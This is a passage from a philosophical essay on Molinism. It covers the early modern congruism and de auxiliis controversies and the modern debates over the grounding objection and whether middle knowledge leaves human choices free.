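Suárez's memorial also contains a suggestion closer to everyday persuasion. Peter would refuse a request at one moment but agree to it at another. Perhaps God gives people grace at the moment and in the circumstances in which God knows they will freely respond. Robert Bellarmine, the Jesuit cardinal who became Molinism's most famous defender in Rome, held a similar view. Theologians call it congruism because the grace is congruous with the person, or suited to them.

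The Catholic Encyclopedia's *Congruism* explains that how well a grace suits someone depends on its strength relative to their circumstances, including their other inclinations at the time. A strong impulse of grace can succeed where a weak one would fail, and a great temptation can defeat even a powerful impulse. Congruists thought the will nearly always follows the motive that suits it better, but never has to.

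Later Jesuits discussed such regularities as "moral necessity". According to Sven Knebel's research, as reported by Marschler, they came to think of it statistically, so that free conduct could be reliable and predictable without being strictly necessary. But even a strong tendency would give God only a good forecast. The congruists' God still needs middle knowledge to be certain that Peter will agree on this occasion.

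Suárez differed from Molina over what God decides first. For Molina, God chooses a whole world knowing who would cooperate with grace in it, and takes that cooperation into account in deciding to save them. In Suárez's view, known as congruism, God first decides whom to save and then selects graces that will succeed with them. This answered the Dominicans' complaint that Molina made God's choice of the saved depend on human merit. Scholars disagree about whether the two Jesuits also differed over what makes grace efficacious. According to the Catholic Encyclopedia, they did not, while Marschler thinks the congruists attributed its efficacy to the gift itself as well as to the person's response. In 1613 Claudio Acquaviva, the head of the Jesuits, ordered them to teach congruism.

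Of the theories in the dispute, this one comes closest to tailoring circumstances to a person. In it, God starts with an aim for one individual and fits the occasion to that aim. Knebel compares the result to "supernatural mass production", because the theologians came to treat each person's decisions as a standardised series of situations, each with a known outcome.

The congruists had trouble with the imaginary case of a creature who would refuse every grace in every possible world, much like an Anna who would lie wherever God placed her. On Suárez's account, God could not carry out a decision to save this creature without overriding her freedom. Suárez's proposed order therefore works only if everyone God decides to save would accept some grace, and God does not control whether they would.

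### From Salamanca to Rome

The dispute began at Salamanca on 20 January 1582, six years before Molina's book appeared. Prudencio de Montemayor, a Jesuit, defended the claim that two people could receive the same grace from God and only one convert, because of their free will. Báñez attacked this as Semipelagian, and the Augustinian friar Luis de León defended Montemayor. The Inquisition admonished León and acquitted Báñez, who had also faced accusations, and Montemayor lost his teaching post. He protested that he had only repeated what his teachers, especially Suárez, had taught him.

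The *Concordia* appeared in 1588 with the approval of the Portuguese Inquisition, including a Dominican reader's. Other Dominicans complained that it repeated Montemayor's errors, and the Grand Inquisitor of Portugal delayed its sale for some months until Molina had written an appendix in his defence. The Catholic Encyclopedia's *Congregatio de Auxiliis* names Báñez as the censor who examined the book during the delay. Torrijos, citing a letter from the Grand Inquisitor's confessor, says it was Francisco Cano. He adds that historians on each side long slanted the story against the other. Báñez did try to have the book put on the Spanish Index of forbidden books in 1590, but he failed.

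The quarrel became public in 1594. At a debate in Valladolid, the Dominican Diego Nuño interrupted so often that the chairman told him the matter had to be settled by reasons, not shouting, and Nuño walked out. Suárez's memorial, written in Spanish for an official of the Inquisition, circulated in Salamanca, and Báñez wrote an angry refutation. The Spanish Inquisition forbade each side to condemn the other's position and collected opinions from bishops, universities and theologians. It sent these to Rome in October 1598, and Báñez thought they would take at least two years to read.

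Pope Clement VIII had already appointed a commission, with no Jesuits or Dominicans on it, to examine the *Concordia*. It recommended a ban in March 1598 and again in November. The pope hesitated, tried to get the two orders to agree, and from 1602 presided over the debates himself. Clement attended 68 sessions, and Paul V, who became pope in 1605, attended another 17. The debates turned to middle knowledge only in July 1604. By then Molina was dead, and Báñez died that October. Politics also affected the proceedings. The king of Spain favoured the Dominicans, while France, which was struggling with Calvinism, leaned towards the Jesuits.

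Most of the theologians whom Paul V consulted wanted him to condemn some of Molina's propositions. But when he met the cardinals on 28 August 1607, only one, a Dominican, favoured condemning the *Concordia*. Bellarmine severely criticised Báñez but did not propose condemning him. The pope concluded that Trent had already affirmed both grace and freedom, and that the two orders disagreed only about whether God moves the will physically or morally. On 5 September he told their superiors that both orders could keep teaching and debating their theories but must not censure each other's. In 1611 the Roman Inquisition forbade anyone to publish on efficacious grace without permission. No pope has since decided the question.

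The decree is poor evidence that the arguments were evenly balanced. Paul V told the king of Spain that he had acted partly to protect the good name of two orders that had served the Church well. But he had grounds for rejecting both charges of heresy. Pelagius had taught that people could be saved without supernatural help, and the Semipelagians that they could at least take the first step towards God on their own. Molina held that grace must come first and that nobody can perform a saving act without it. His critics were right only that, on his account, two people with equal help can differ because of something God does not give. Báñez was not a Calvinist, because he insisted that a person under grace keeps the power to refuse. Yet on his theory nobody whom God moves with efficacious grace ever uses that power, and it is hard to explain what having it amounts to.

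### Moving a will or planning around it

The question that Paul V left open can be asked about any agent who wants to control what someone else does. Moving Anna's will may seem obviously worse than leaving it alone and planning around it. Molina's God cannot choose what she would do, so it limits his plan even though she never learns of it, whereas under premotion nothing about her limits the plan.

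But this limit matters only while God is choosing a plan. Once God has found a situation in which Anna would tell the truth, she is as certain to tell it there as she would be if God moved her. Marschler describes how Jesuit theology turned into strategic planning on God's behalf, meant to keep human freedom from disrupting God's purposes. He also reports that some recent theologians regard congruism and premotion as equally problematic attacks on freedom. They have a good case if the objection is that another agent has the final say over how Anna's life goes. If the objection is that her choices are not her own, Molina's method is better, because on his account nothing makes her choose as she does.

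Báñez's account also has a merit, since his God gives people a clearer view of the good in moving them to it, while someone who arranges people's circumstances need not improve their understanding. Suárez's example of asking Peter at the right moment is harmless if Peter agrees because he has had time to think, but less harmless if the right moment is when he is too tired to refuse. In both cases the person asking knows what Peter will say and does not interfere with his will.

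Some Thomists reject the choice between the two methods. In *A Sketch of the Controversy de auxiliis* (2020), Matava argues that both orders wrongly pictured God's causing as a kind of force that passes from cause to effect. On that picture, either God determines the creature, as the Dominicans thought, or the creature determines God, as the Dominicans accused the Jesuits of thinking. Matava's doctoral thesis, *Divine causality and human free choice* (2010), proposes that God creates the whole of a free choice, including the fact that it is up to the person who makes it, but is not a prior condition that determines it.

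It is not clear how a choice can be wholly God's creation and still be up to Ruth, and anyone who doubted that premotion leaves her free will probably have the same doubt here. Even if the proposal succeeds, it applies only to a creator. Anyone else who wants Ruth to answer the telephone has to act on her or on her surroundings.

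## The grounding objection: what makes claims about unmade choices true

Molina's God can plan around Anna only if there are truths about what she would do in situations she may never face. Báñez could trace such truths to God's decrees, but Molinists cannot. Many philosophers think that Molinists have no other way to explain what makes them true, and that there are no such truths. Flint thinks this problem, called the grounding objection, is the main reason philosophers don't accept middle knowledge.

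### The siege that never happened

Robert Adams gave the objection its modern form in *Middle Knowledge and the Problem of Evil* (1977). He returns to the story of Keilah and asks what could make it true that Saul would besiege the town if David stayed there.

A correct prediction corresponds to the event it predicts. The claim that Saul would have besieged the city if David had stayed has no such event to correspond to, because David left and there was no siege. David's staying would not have logically guaranteed one. It might have causally guaranteed one, given everything else about the situation, but then Saul would not have acted freely in the libertarian sense. The remaining possible grounds are Saul's character and his apparent intention to attack, but free agents can act out of character or change their minds, so these facts support only the weaker claim that he would *probably* have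 besieged the city.

The argument can be stated in steps using a later term, "truthmaker", which means something in reality that makes a statement true.

1. A counterfactual of freedom is true only if it has a truthmaker.
2. Before God decides what to create, nobody has made any choices, so no actual choice is its truthmaker.
3. God's will is not its truthmaker, because Molinists hold that God has no control over it.
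4. The person's character and circumstances are not its truthmaker, because they do not settle a libertarian choice.
5. Nothing else could be its truthmaker.
6. Therefore no counterfactual of freedom is true before God decides what to create, and God has no middle knowledge.

Adams says more cautiously that he does not understand what it would be for the claim about Saul to be true. (In 1991 he added a separate argument, that such truths would take away people's freedom.) Suárez believed he did understand it, holding that a merely possible person has a basic property of being someone who would do a certain thing in a certain situation, and that nothing inside or outside the person explains why they have this property rather than the opposite one. Anyone who doubts that merely possible people can have properties might assign the property to God's idea of the person instead, but then what Saul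 would do would depend on a property of God's idea rather than on Saul.

Adams finds Suárez's answer the least clearly unsatisfactory, since it is hard to refute people who claim to grasp a basic notion that you do not. Otte (1987), defending the other side in *A defense of middle knowledge*, also leaves the dispute unresolved. He says that Adams has not shown these conditionals to be necessarily false, but concedes that he himself has not shown them to be possibly true.

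### Running the same moment again

A thought experiment by Peter van Inwagen shows what it means for character and circumstances to leave a choice open. Alice has to choose between lying and telling the truth. Nothing determines which she will do, and she tells the truth. God then returns the universe to exactly its state a minute earlier and lets it run again, repeating this a thousand times. Alice lies in some runs and tells the truth in others, and we may suppose the proportions settle at about half and half.

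Van Inwagen's own worry was that what Alice does on any one run looks like a matter of chance, which seems no better for free will than determinism. According to van Woudenberg (2020), van Inwagen concluded that this kind of freedom is a mystery he cannot dispel. The story also raises a problem for Molinists. Suppose God considers one more run and decides against it. Alice and her surroundings would have been the same as on the other thousand runs, and she lied on about half of those. That record supports the claim that she would have had an even chance of lying, but it is hard to see what could make it true that she would have lied, or that she would not have.

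William Lane Craig (2001), in *Middle Knowledge, Truth-Makers, and the “Grounding Objection”*, replies that each run is a separate occasion and so a different set of circumstances, and that on each of them Alice would do something. This is consistent, and God needs only one truth for each occasion. But the runs differ only in their position in the sequence, not in anything that could influence Alice. We therefore could not infer from what she would do on the sixth run how someone like her responds to a situation like this one.

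A Molinist could instead deny that the outcomes would vary. If Alice would tell the truth in exactly this situation, she will tell it on all thousand runs. This would fit *The Problem of Luck and Free Will* (Smith 2017), which argues that believers in free will can avoid van Inwagen's problem if there are true counterfactuals of freedom. But determinism would also produce a thousand identical results. The Molinist would have to say that Alice was able to lie on each run and that it is simply true that she never would.

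### Whether one of each pair must be true

Suárez had a quick argument that there must be truths of this kind. Either Saul would besiege the city if David stayed, or he would not. Suárez took these to be contradictories, so that one of them has to be true. The principle behind this is called conditional excluded middle:

(*p* > *q*) or (*p* > not-*q*).

Adams rejects it, and credits Diego Álvarez with seeing the mistake in the sixteenth century. To contradict a conditional, one must deny the whole conditional, not only its second clause. The denial of "if David stayed, Saul would besiege the city" is therefore "it is not true that if David stayed, Saul would besiege the city". Someone who thinks that Saul might or might not have besieged the city can accept this denial without claiming that Saul would have stayed away.

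David Lewis gave a counterexample to the principle of conditional excluded middle. Verdi was Italian and Bizet was French. A world in which both are Italian seems no further from ours than one in which both are French. On Lewis's account, it is then false that Bizet would have been Italian if the two had been compatriots, and also false that he would not have been. Stalnaker defended the principle by saying that in such a tie one of the two conditionals is true but it is indeterminate which. This defence does not help the Molinist, because middle knowledge requires God to know which one is true.

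The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports two Molinist answers. One is that the tie may reflect only our ignorance of how to compare worlds. The other is that the composers could be made compatriots in two ways, by changing Verdi's nationality or Bizet's, whereas in a choice only one thing can vary. Craig therefore defends the principle only for conditionals whose first clause includes the whole history of the world up to the choice. If Anna were free in exactly that situation, she would have to lie or not lie, and Craig asks what third option there could be.

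Anna has no third option, but this shows only that she would either lie or not lie, which is *p* > (*q* or not-*q*). It does not follow that one of these in particular is what she would do. Davison (2004), in *Craig on the Grounding Objection to Middle Knowledge*, thinks this argument comes too close to assuming what it should prove. Adding detail also makes the Molinist's position harder to defend. Specifying that Verdi was born in Paris breaks the tie between the composers, but no detail about the time before Anna's choice will break the tie in her case, because libertarians hold that a world in which she lies and a world in which she does not can be alike in every earlier respect.

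Comparing worlds in other respects does not help much. Adams points out that if later history counted, the world most like ours in which David stays in Keilah would probably be one in which Saul leaves him alone, since our world had no siege, but that is no reason to think Saul would have done so. If similarity of character were decisive, it would never be true that someone might have acted out of character. And God could hardly find out what people would do by comparing worlds with the actual one before deciding which world would be actual. Bergmann (2024), in *Modest Molinism*, avoids these problems by treating talk of near and distant worlds as a picturesque way of saying what the conditionals mean, but on that reading such talk cannot also explain what makes them true.

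The remaining argument is that "might not" contradicts "would". Keith DeRose denies that they always conflict. A baseball player who stood in the wrong place when a fielder made a long catch can truly say that he would have scored if he had waited on his base. He can also admit that he might have tripped. DeRose takes this "might" to mean only that, for all the speaker knows, he would have tripped. Bergmann accepts this sense of "might" but thinks there is another. When a physicist says that a photon might or might not have gone through the left slit, she is describing something open in nature, not a gap in her knowledge.

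Libertarians who say that Saul might not have attacked usually mean "might" in the physicist's sense. A Molinist who holds that he would have attacked must say that Saul was *able* to hold back but that, in the physicist's sense, it is false that he might have held back. This is logically consistent, since people have many abilities they would not use, but it is odd to say this of a choice that nothing had settled.

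### Truths that nothing makes true

Plantinga replied to Adams by questioning whether truths need grounds at all. He found it much clearer that some counterfactuals of freedom are at least possibly true than that every truth must have a ground.

Craig develops this reply. Adams had later asked who or what *causes* counterfactuals of freedom to be true, but making something true is different from causing it to be true. If anything makes it true that the god Baal does not exist, it is Baal's non-existence, which does not cause anything. Many other truths have no obvious truthmaker among existing things. Examples are that dinosaurs are extinct and that a rigid rod would have contracted if it had moved through the aether of nineteenth-century physics, which does not exist. Truthmaker theory also has internal problems. The logician Greg Restall showed that on its usual axioms every truthmaker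 makes every truth true, so that snow's being white makes it true that grass is green. Some defenders of the theory already allow truths without truthmakers, and Craig sees no reason why counterfactuals of freedom should not be among them.

If they do need truthmakers, he proposes "counterfacts". For example, the statement that he would buy a Mercedes if he were rich is true because of the fact that he would. Davison, though inclined to Molinism himself, finds this unsatisfying, because the counterfact needs explaining as much as the statement does. He thinks the objection was always about explanation, and he narrows it so that the dinosaur example no longer applies. He suggests that a truth about a particular human being must be explained by that person's actual situation.

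In this principle, a person's "actual situation" must include past situations, and presumably future ones, because Napoleon lost the Battle of Waterloo but is not in any situation now. A Molinist may ask why it should not also include situations that the person *would* have been in. Freddoso argues along these lines that if a statement about tomorrow is true today because there will be grounds for it tomorrow, a conditional can be true because there would be grounds for it if its condition held. But the parallel is imperfect, because Napoleon's defeat did happen and Ruth's answering the telephone tomorrow will happen if she is going to answer it, whereas Saul's siege of Keilah never happens.

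Craig also argues that anyone who asks why Anna would lie in public implicitly denies her libertarian freedom, because on the libertarian view it is just a fact that she would. This does not follow, because libertarians hold that when Anna makes a choice, nothing earlier determines it, and as Davison observes, they need not add that there are truths about her choices before God creates anything.

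Trenton Merricks gives a more careful defence in *Truth and Molinism* (2011). He too rejects truthmakers, but he keeps the ordinary idea that truth depends on the world. "There are no white ravens" is true because there are no white ravens, whether or not their absence exists as a further entity. In the same way, "Anna would lie in public" is true because she would lie if she were asked in public. Merricks says that the world has a "subjunctive aspect", meaning only that various things would happen under various conditions.

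To show that this is not special pleading for free will, Merricks borrows an example from Lewis. A fragile glass would normally shatter if someone struck it. But suppose a sorcerer is fond of this glass and would cast a spell to toughen it the instant anyone struck it. Then it would not shatter, though in itself it is no different from other glasses from the same production line. So "it would shatter if struck" is true only if there is no such sorcerer, and neither the glass's fragility nor its molecular structure guarantees that. Merricks concludes that the conditional about the glass has no truthmaker either, and that demanding one for the conditional about Anna would be a double standard.

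This is a good argument against the premise that every true conditional needs a truthmaker, but Anna's case still differs from the glass's. Once we know the structure of the glass, the laws of nature and the absence of sorcerers, we know what would happen to the glass, but the same sort of information about Anna leaves open what she would do. An objector can therefore drop the premise about truthmakers and say instead that two worlds cannot differ *only* in what someone would have done in a situation that never arises, a claim Molinists have to deny.

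Craig has a partial answer to Hasker, who claimed that truths about what would happen must rest on truths about what is the case, as the conditional about the glass rests on the glass's nature and causal powers. Craig replies that these powers depend on the laws of nature, and that laws are equivalent to statements about what would happen. If so, everybody has to accept some conditional facts that rest on nothing further. But a law covers many cases, and we can observe it in the ones that actually occur. A truth about what Anna would do in one complete situation that never arises makes no difference to anything that happens, unless God consults it. The objection shows how much a Molinist has to accept without explanation, though it does not prove that there are no such truths.

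### Possible people of flesh and blood

Sijuwade (2022), in *Middle Knowledge and the Grounding Objection*, tries to supply the missing truthmakers using Lewis's view that other possible worlds are as real as ours and contain people as concrete as we are, but aren't connected to our world in space or time. If Lewis was right, there are people for the counterfactuals to be about before God decides anything.

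Lewis's original theory does not suit a Molinist. Each individual exists in only one world and has mere counterparts in others, so each world would have a separate God. The worlds would also exist independently of God. And since "actual" would mean only "in this world", God could not choose which world to make actual. Sijuwade therefore combines later revisions of the theory by Kris McDaniel and Philip Bricker. In his version, worlds are regions of space and time, and one individual can be located in many of them. God necessarily sustains all the worlds and freely gives one of them a special status, actuality.

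This gives God a choice of worlds again, but it still does not settle what Anna *would* do. If she is free in public, there is a world in which she lies and another, exactly the same up to that moment, in which she tells the truth. Both are real on this theory, so she *could* do either. For it to be true that she *would* do one of them, something has to mark one of the two worlds as feasible. Sijuwade says that the feasible worlds are a subset of the possible ones, but he does not explain what puts a world in the subset.

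### Modest Molinism

Bergmann accepts that counterfactuals of freedom have no grounds and asks how many of them a Molinist needs. Many philosophers accept a principle called centering, which says that *p* > *q* is true whenever *p* and *q* are both true. On this principle, if someone strikes a match and it lights, then it was true that it would light if struck. Bergmann doubts the principle. There are many normal ways to strike a match, and perhaps some of them would have failed, in which case we could truly say only that it might light if struck. Likewise, if Eve gives in to temptation in a garden, it may not have been true that she would give in if tempted in a garden, since much depends on how she is tempted.

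A standard Molinist replies that once the situation is described in enough detail, there is a truth about what Eve would do, not only about what she might do. Bergmann thinks that, for all we know, even the fullest description sometimes leaves it true only that someone like Eve might give in and might not. God could still control everything by never creating such situations. Suppose we change one entry in the model with Anna and Ben, so that Anna *might* lie in public and might not. Two of God's four options now have uncertain results. The other two, in which Anna answers in private, are as reliable as before. God could use only those or could take a risk, and Bergmann thinks a perfect being might do either.

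He is equally cautious about which lists of conditionals are possible, so he does not endorse Plantinga's claim that everyone could have suffered from transworld depravity. He also admits that, for all we know, God could have faced a list with no useful "would" conditionals. In that case God could not have controlled any free act.

The modest version makes fewer claims about what people would freely choose, but those it keeps are just as hard to explain, since Adams's question arises for even one. It also raises a new question about why "would" claims are true of some undetermined choices when only "might" claims are true of others.

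Bergmann also answers an objection from Dean Zimmerman. If nothing about a person makes these conditionals true, they could apparently depend on anything. Zimmerman imagines specks of dust that existed before the Big Bang. If they had formed one pattern, Eve would have given in, and if they had formed another, she would have resisted, though the dust has no effect on her. Bergmann replies that only a person's mental states and things that can affect those states are relevant to what that person would freely do. The restriction is sensible and consistent with the view that the conditionals have no grounds, but someone who holds that view cannot easily say why the restriction is true. It also makes Craig's reply to the replays harder to accept, since the number of a replay affects Alice no more than the dust affects Eve.

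### How God could know such truths

Some critics say that even if the conditionals are true, God would have no way of finding out which ones are. Molina's appeal to supercomprehension does not help. Adams reports that Suárez rejected it, arguing that to comprehend something is already to understand all there is to understand about it. Timothy O'Connor argues that God would have to be aware of whatever grounds the conditionals, and that nothing grounds them. Katherin Rogers and Richard Swinburne think that God's knowledge would need a causal link to the people or actions concerned, which do not yet exist.

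Mooney (2020), in *How God Knows Counterfactuals of Freedom*, answers all of them with a theory of God's knowledge that William Alston proposed for other reasons. On this theory, God is directly aware of every fact, much as a mind is aware of its own present thoughts, and does not rely on inference or evidence. Mooney adds that a fact is something's having a property. Truth is a property of propositions, the things we state and believe, so it is itself a fact that the proposition "Anna would lie in public" is true. God can be directly aware of that fact without being aware of anything that grounds it.

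Mooney openly assumes that some of these propositions are true. On that assumption, his answer works, and the question of how God knows them raises no new difficulty. But his answer does not help with the grounding objection, because awareness that a proposition is true does not explain why it, rather than its rival, is true.

### If only "would probably" is true

Only God could know the conditionals in this way. Everyone else has to judge from people's character and past behaviour, as in a statistical forecast. This evidence supports only the weaker claim that Adams accepted, about what a person would probably do. Adams notes that this would have been enough for David, who had good reason to leave Keilah if Saul would *probably* besiege it. Davison thinks that all our planning around other people rests on such probabilities. He applies this to Plantinga's example of the mayor who would have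 taken a slightly larger bribe, which we find convincing because we know that he took the smaller one. Before creation the mayor had taken no bribes, so God would have no such evidence. But God could still know how likely a person with a given character would be to take one.

A God who knew only probabilities would govern differently. Suppose Anna has a 90% chance of telling the truth in private, Ben has a 90% chance of telling it in public, and their choices don't affect each other. If God puts each of them where they are most likely to be honest, the chance that both tell the truth is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. There is an 18% chance that exactly one lies and a 1% chance that both do.

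Small uncertainties also add up. If a plan depends on a hundred independent choices, each with a 99% chance of going the right way, the chance that all of them do is about 37%. With a thousand such choices, it is about one in 23,000. God could do much better by adjusting the plan as people made their choices, as open theists suppose, and could still be nearly certain of many large outcomes. But God could not be sure, before creating anything, that every detail would turn out as planned.

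This would not weaken Plantinga's reply to the argument from evil. If there are no truths about what free people would do, God had no way to guarantee that they would always do right, whether or not they have transworld depravity. Adams thinks Plantinga freed part of his argument from the assumption of middle knowledge. Prophecy is harder to explain, because a God who knew only that Peter would very probably deny Jesus could have been wrong.

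## Whether people are free if God plans with such truths

Suppose the grounding objection fails and it is true that Anna would lie in public. On Molina's account, this was true before God decided to create anything, so it would have been true even if Anna had never existed. Adams (1991), in *An Anti-Molinist Argument*, finds it hard to see how it can then be up to Anna whether she lies. Molinists reply that nothing causes her to lie, and the dispute is about whether that is enough to make her free.

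### Whether people make these truths true

William Hasker has argued since 1986 that middle knowledge would leave people unable to act otherwise than they do. In his example, Elizabeth accepts a research grant, and it was already true that she would accept it if somebody offered it. Merricks sets out the argument in three steps:

1. Elizabeth does not bring about the truth that she would accept. The only way she could do so is by accepting. But Hasker thinks this truth is more fundamental than truths that rest on the laws of nature, because it is beyond God's control. So if Elizabeth had not accepted the grant, that would have been because nobody offered it, and it would still have been true that she would accept.
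2. If accepting does not bring about the truth that she would accept, then refusing could not bring about the truth that she would refuse. So she cannot bring about that truth at all.
3. If she refused, it would have to be true that she would refuse. Hasker holds that anyone with the power to do something also has the power to bring about whatever is not yet true but would have to be true if they did it. Elizabeth lacks the second power here, so she lacks the first, and she cannot refuse.

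Flint replies that Elizabeth could have refused, and that if she had, it would have been false that she would accept. He calls this counterfactual power. Cohen (2015), in *Molinists (Still) Cannot Endorse the Consequence Argument*, points out that Flint does not claim her refusal would have *made* the counterfactual false. No Molinist can claim this, because the counterfactuals were true before God decided whether she would exist. Hasker can agree about what would have been true if she had refused, but he denies that she could have refused, and Flint's reply assumes that she could.

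Merricks goes further and claims that Elizabeth does bring about the counterfactual's truth. By Hasker's definition, people bring something about if they cause something that, together with the world's earlier history, guarantees it, when that history alone does not. Elizabeth causes her own acceptance in those circumstances, and the counterfactual's truth depends on that acceptance. In *Replies to Hasker and Zimmerman* (2011), he adds that a truth is not fundamental just because God cannot control it. On a libertarian view, God also cannot make Elizabeth freely accept, yet nobody thinks her acceptance is more fundamental than the laws of nature.

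Merricks also argues that Hasker's reasoning threatens everyone who believes in libertarian freedom and accepts centering for free choices. They hold, for instance, that if Smith was offered a bribe and took it, then it is true that he would take it if offered. The non-Molinists among them can reply that Smith's act explains why this conditional is true. Molinists can't give this reply, because they hold that God consulted the conditional before deciding whether Smith would exist.

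Hasker gave a different argument in *A new anti-Molinist argument* (1999), that the counterfactuals follow from events in the world's history, which nobody can now affect. Flint replied in *A new anti-anti-Molinist argument* (1999) that Molinists need not count the counterfactuals as part of that history, though he admitted that some of what Molinists have to say is surprising. Cunningham argued in *Where Hasker's Anti-Molinist Argument Goes Wrong* (2016) that Hasker's case fails even if the counterfactuals are part of that history, because it undermines his own proof of the principle about powers in the third step. In *Molinism's Freedom Problem* (2017), Hasker conceded two small faults but kept the argument.

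### Adams's argument from the order of explanation

Adams thought he could simplify Hasker's argument by asking only which facts come before which in the order of explanation:

1. According to Molinism, the counterfactuals about us are explanatorily prior to God's decision to create us.
2. That decision is prior to our existence, and our existence is prior to all our choices.
3. If one thing is prior to a second, and the second to a third, the first is prior to the third.
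4. So the counterfactuals are prior to all our choices.
5. If someone acts freely, no truth that rules out her refraining is prior to her choosing and acting as she does.
6. The truth that Anna would lie in these circumstances rules out her refraining in them.
7. So Anna does not lie freely.

Adams expected Molinists to attack the fifth step. They might say that a free act need only help explain whatever rules out the alternative. Anna's lie and the counterfactual could then help explain each other. Adams asks how her lie could help explain a truth that came before God's decision to create her. He also thinks the fifth step expresses a separate libertarian conviction that whatever comes before a free choice must leave the alternative open.

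Craig objected in *Robert Adams's New Anti-Molinist Argument* (1994) that the third step wrongly assumes that explanatory priority is transitive, so that the first item in a chain is prior to the last. He later gave an example in which John is going to a party because Mary is going, and Mary is going because John is. If priority were transitive, John would be going because John is going, which is absurd. Craig concluded that Adams had used one name for several relations, and that no single relation both connects the whole chain and threatens freedom.

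Flint attacked the fifth step with a case modelled on Harry Frankfurt's. Cuthbert is deciding whether to buy an iguana. God has set up a mechanism that will make him buy it if and only if he does not decide to buy it himself. He decides to buy it, so the mechanism does nothing. The arrangement guaranteed in advance that he would buy the iguana, yet he seems to buy it freely.

### Eve's sin on a graph

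Climenhaga and Rubio (2022) argue in *Molinism: Explaining our Freedom Away* that the debate stalled partly because the two sides could not agree on what explanatory priority is. They define it with a directed acyclic graph, a diagram that researchers also use to study causes. Each node stands for a fact, each arrow runs from one fact to another that it directly influences, and no path of arrows leads back to its starting point. One fact is prior to another if a path leads from the first to the second. A fact can be prior to another without explaining it. For example, Sally's smoking influences whether she gets lung cancer, but if she stays healthy, her smoking does not explain why.

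Their example is Eve, who sins when a serpent tempts her. The main path in the Molinist's graph is:

counterfactuals → God's middle knowledge → God's decision to create → Eve's circumstances → Eve's sin

Natural knowledge also influences the decision, and Eve's earlier circumstances and actions influence her present circumstances. The last arrow on the path represents only influence, because libertarians agree that circumstances give people reasons and opportunities without determining what they do.

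A set of facts *fully explains* an event if every fact in the set is prior to the event, anything further back influences the event only through the set, and the set logically guarantees the event. God's decision and the counterfactuals are both prior to Eve's sin, and together they guarantee it, because the decision puts her in front of the serpent and one of the counterfactuals is that she would sin there.

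Perhaps something further back influences Eve's sin by another path. For example, a contingent fact about her essence might both make the counterfactual true and directly influence her act. We can then add this fact to the set. The larger set is still prior to her sin and still guarantees it, and it leaves out no such influence. Either way, some set of facts fully explains her sin, and by the same reasoning it fully explains everything else she ever does, including her deliberation and earlier choices.

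The argument also needs a premise about freedom. Climenhaga and Rubio hold that people do not act freely if a single set of facts fully explains both the act and everything they do that influences it. This allows Cuthbert to be free, because nothing fully explains his decision. It also gives plausible results in two cases about a man called Plum. If neuroscientists press a button that makes Plum decide to kill White, he is not free. But if he had found out about the button and secretly paid them to press it, for fear of losing his nerve, he seems responsible, because nothing else fully explains his paying them. In a Molinist world, something else fully explains everything Eve does, so she is not free.

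Craig's charge of ambiguity has less force against this version. Climenhaga and Rubio argue that we need a general notion of priority because some explanations combine different kinds of priority. Suppose a friend bets a dollar that he can pick eight people who were all born on different days of the week. He loses for a mathematical reason, since there are only seven days, and losing causes him to pay, so the mathematics helps explain why he pays. Craig's own example assumes that nothing explains itself, and the rule against loops accounts for that.

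The argument does not apply to a God who merely knows the future. If God's foreknowledge depends on what Eve does, the last arrow runs from her sin to God's knowledge of it. Her sin then explains the only fact in the graph that guarantees it. But this knowledge cannot help God decide whether to put her in front of the serpent. The argument also does not apply to an arranger who knows only what people will *probably* do, because a probability does not guarantee the act.

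### What a Molinist could deny

A Molinist can't easily reject the claim that something fully explains all of Eve's acts. If her sin explained the counterfactual, the explanations would form a loop, because God relied on the counterfactual in deciding to create her. A Molinist could say instead that the counterfactual and the circumstances guarantee her sin without explaining it. But then a truth already in place before creation would have to match what Eve later does, and nothing would explain why.

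The premise about freedom is the better one to deny. One way to deny it is to say that Eve's sin is her own if facts about her essence explain it. But a Molinist needs these facts to be contingent, and Eve did nothing to influence them, so it seems to be luck that she has the essence of someone who sins. Another way is to accept compatibilism, but then it is unclear why God should not determine what people would do, as Báñez thought he does. Ken Perszyk suggests that even if compatibilism is true, God might be unable to do this because it would be manipulation. Climenhaga and Rubio answer that necessary facts about each person's essence could settle what people do, with no influence from God and no luck.

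A Molinist would give up less by holding that only *causal* determination takes away freedom. This view keeps the counterfactuals, God's planning and the claim that no causes determine Eve's act. But it gives up the libertarian idea that a free agent must be the ultimate source of her acts. The Molinist would also have to explain why facts beyond Eve's control take away her freedom if they guarantee her act through causes, but not if they guarantee it in some other way.

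### Adam and his substitute

Law (2023), in *If Molinism is true, what can you do?*, describes a case in which God's planning itself seems to leave a person unable to do otherwise. God wants the first person in the garden to eat the forbidden fruit freely. Only Adam and one other possible man would do so, and God slightly prefers Adam. If it had not been true that Adam would eat, God would have created the other man instead, and Adam would never have existed. Adam eats, and the question is whether he could have refrained.

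Law gives two reasons to think people are not free if God plans with such truths. First, Adam is like Tim, who travels back in time to kill his grandfather, then a young man. If Tim succeeded, he would never have been born and could not have done it. Similarly, if Adam refrained from eating the fruit, God would not have put him in the garden, and he would not have been there to refrain. Second, for Adam to be in the garden and refrain, either the other man would not have eaten the fruit or God would have wanted something else. It is hard to believe that Adam has any power over what another man would do or what God would choose.

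But there is also a good case that Adam *can* refrain. It is only contingently true that he would eat the fruit, so in some possible world he is in exactly the same garden and does not eat it. The description of the garden already includes every fact that bears on what he is able to do. Law adds that nobody is coercing him and that he likes vegetables as much as fruit, so it would be strange if he could not refrain.

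One could distinguish two senses of "can", as philosophers often do about Tim. Tim can kill his grandfather in that he has a gun and the skill to use it, but he cannot in that his own existence depends on his grandfather's survival. Law replies that a Molinist must still say which sense matters for freedom. The puzzle does not arise for everyone, since God might have put some people in their circumstances regardless of what they would do there. But it arises more often the more closely God fits circumstances to the choices people would make.

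Craig accepts that someone in Adam's position cannot choose otherwise, but says that person is still free because nothing causes the choice. Koons (2022), in *Some Puzzles About Molinist Conditionals*, thinks this would be tolerable in a few odd cases like Cuthbert's, but does not think people could be free in a world where they could rarely or never do otherwise.

### A conditional that someone could defy

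Koons, a critic of Molinism, offers Molinists a way to defend human freedom. Almost everyone assumes that if it is true that Anna would lie in public, and she is in public, then it follows necessarily that she lies. Koons suggests treating this inference as certain in the actual world but not necessary, just as people can be certain that they exist even though they might never have existed. On this proposal, there is a possible world in which Anna would lie in public, is in public, and tells the truth. She has the power to act contrary to the counterfactual, but God is certain that she will not.

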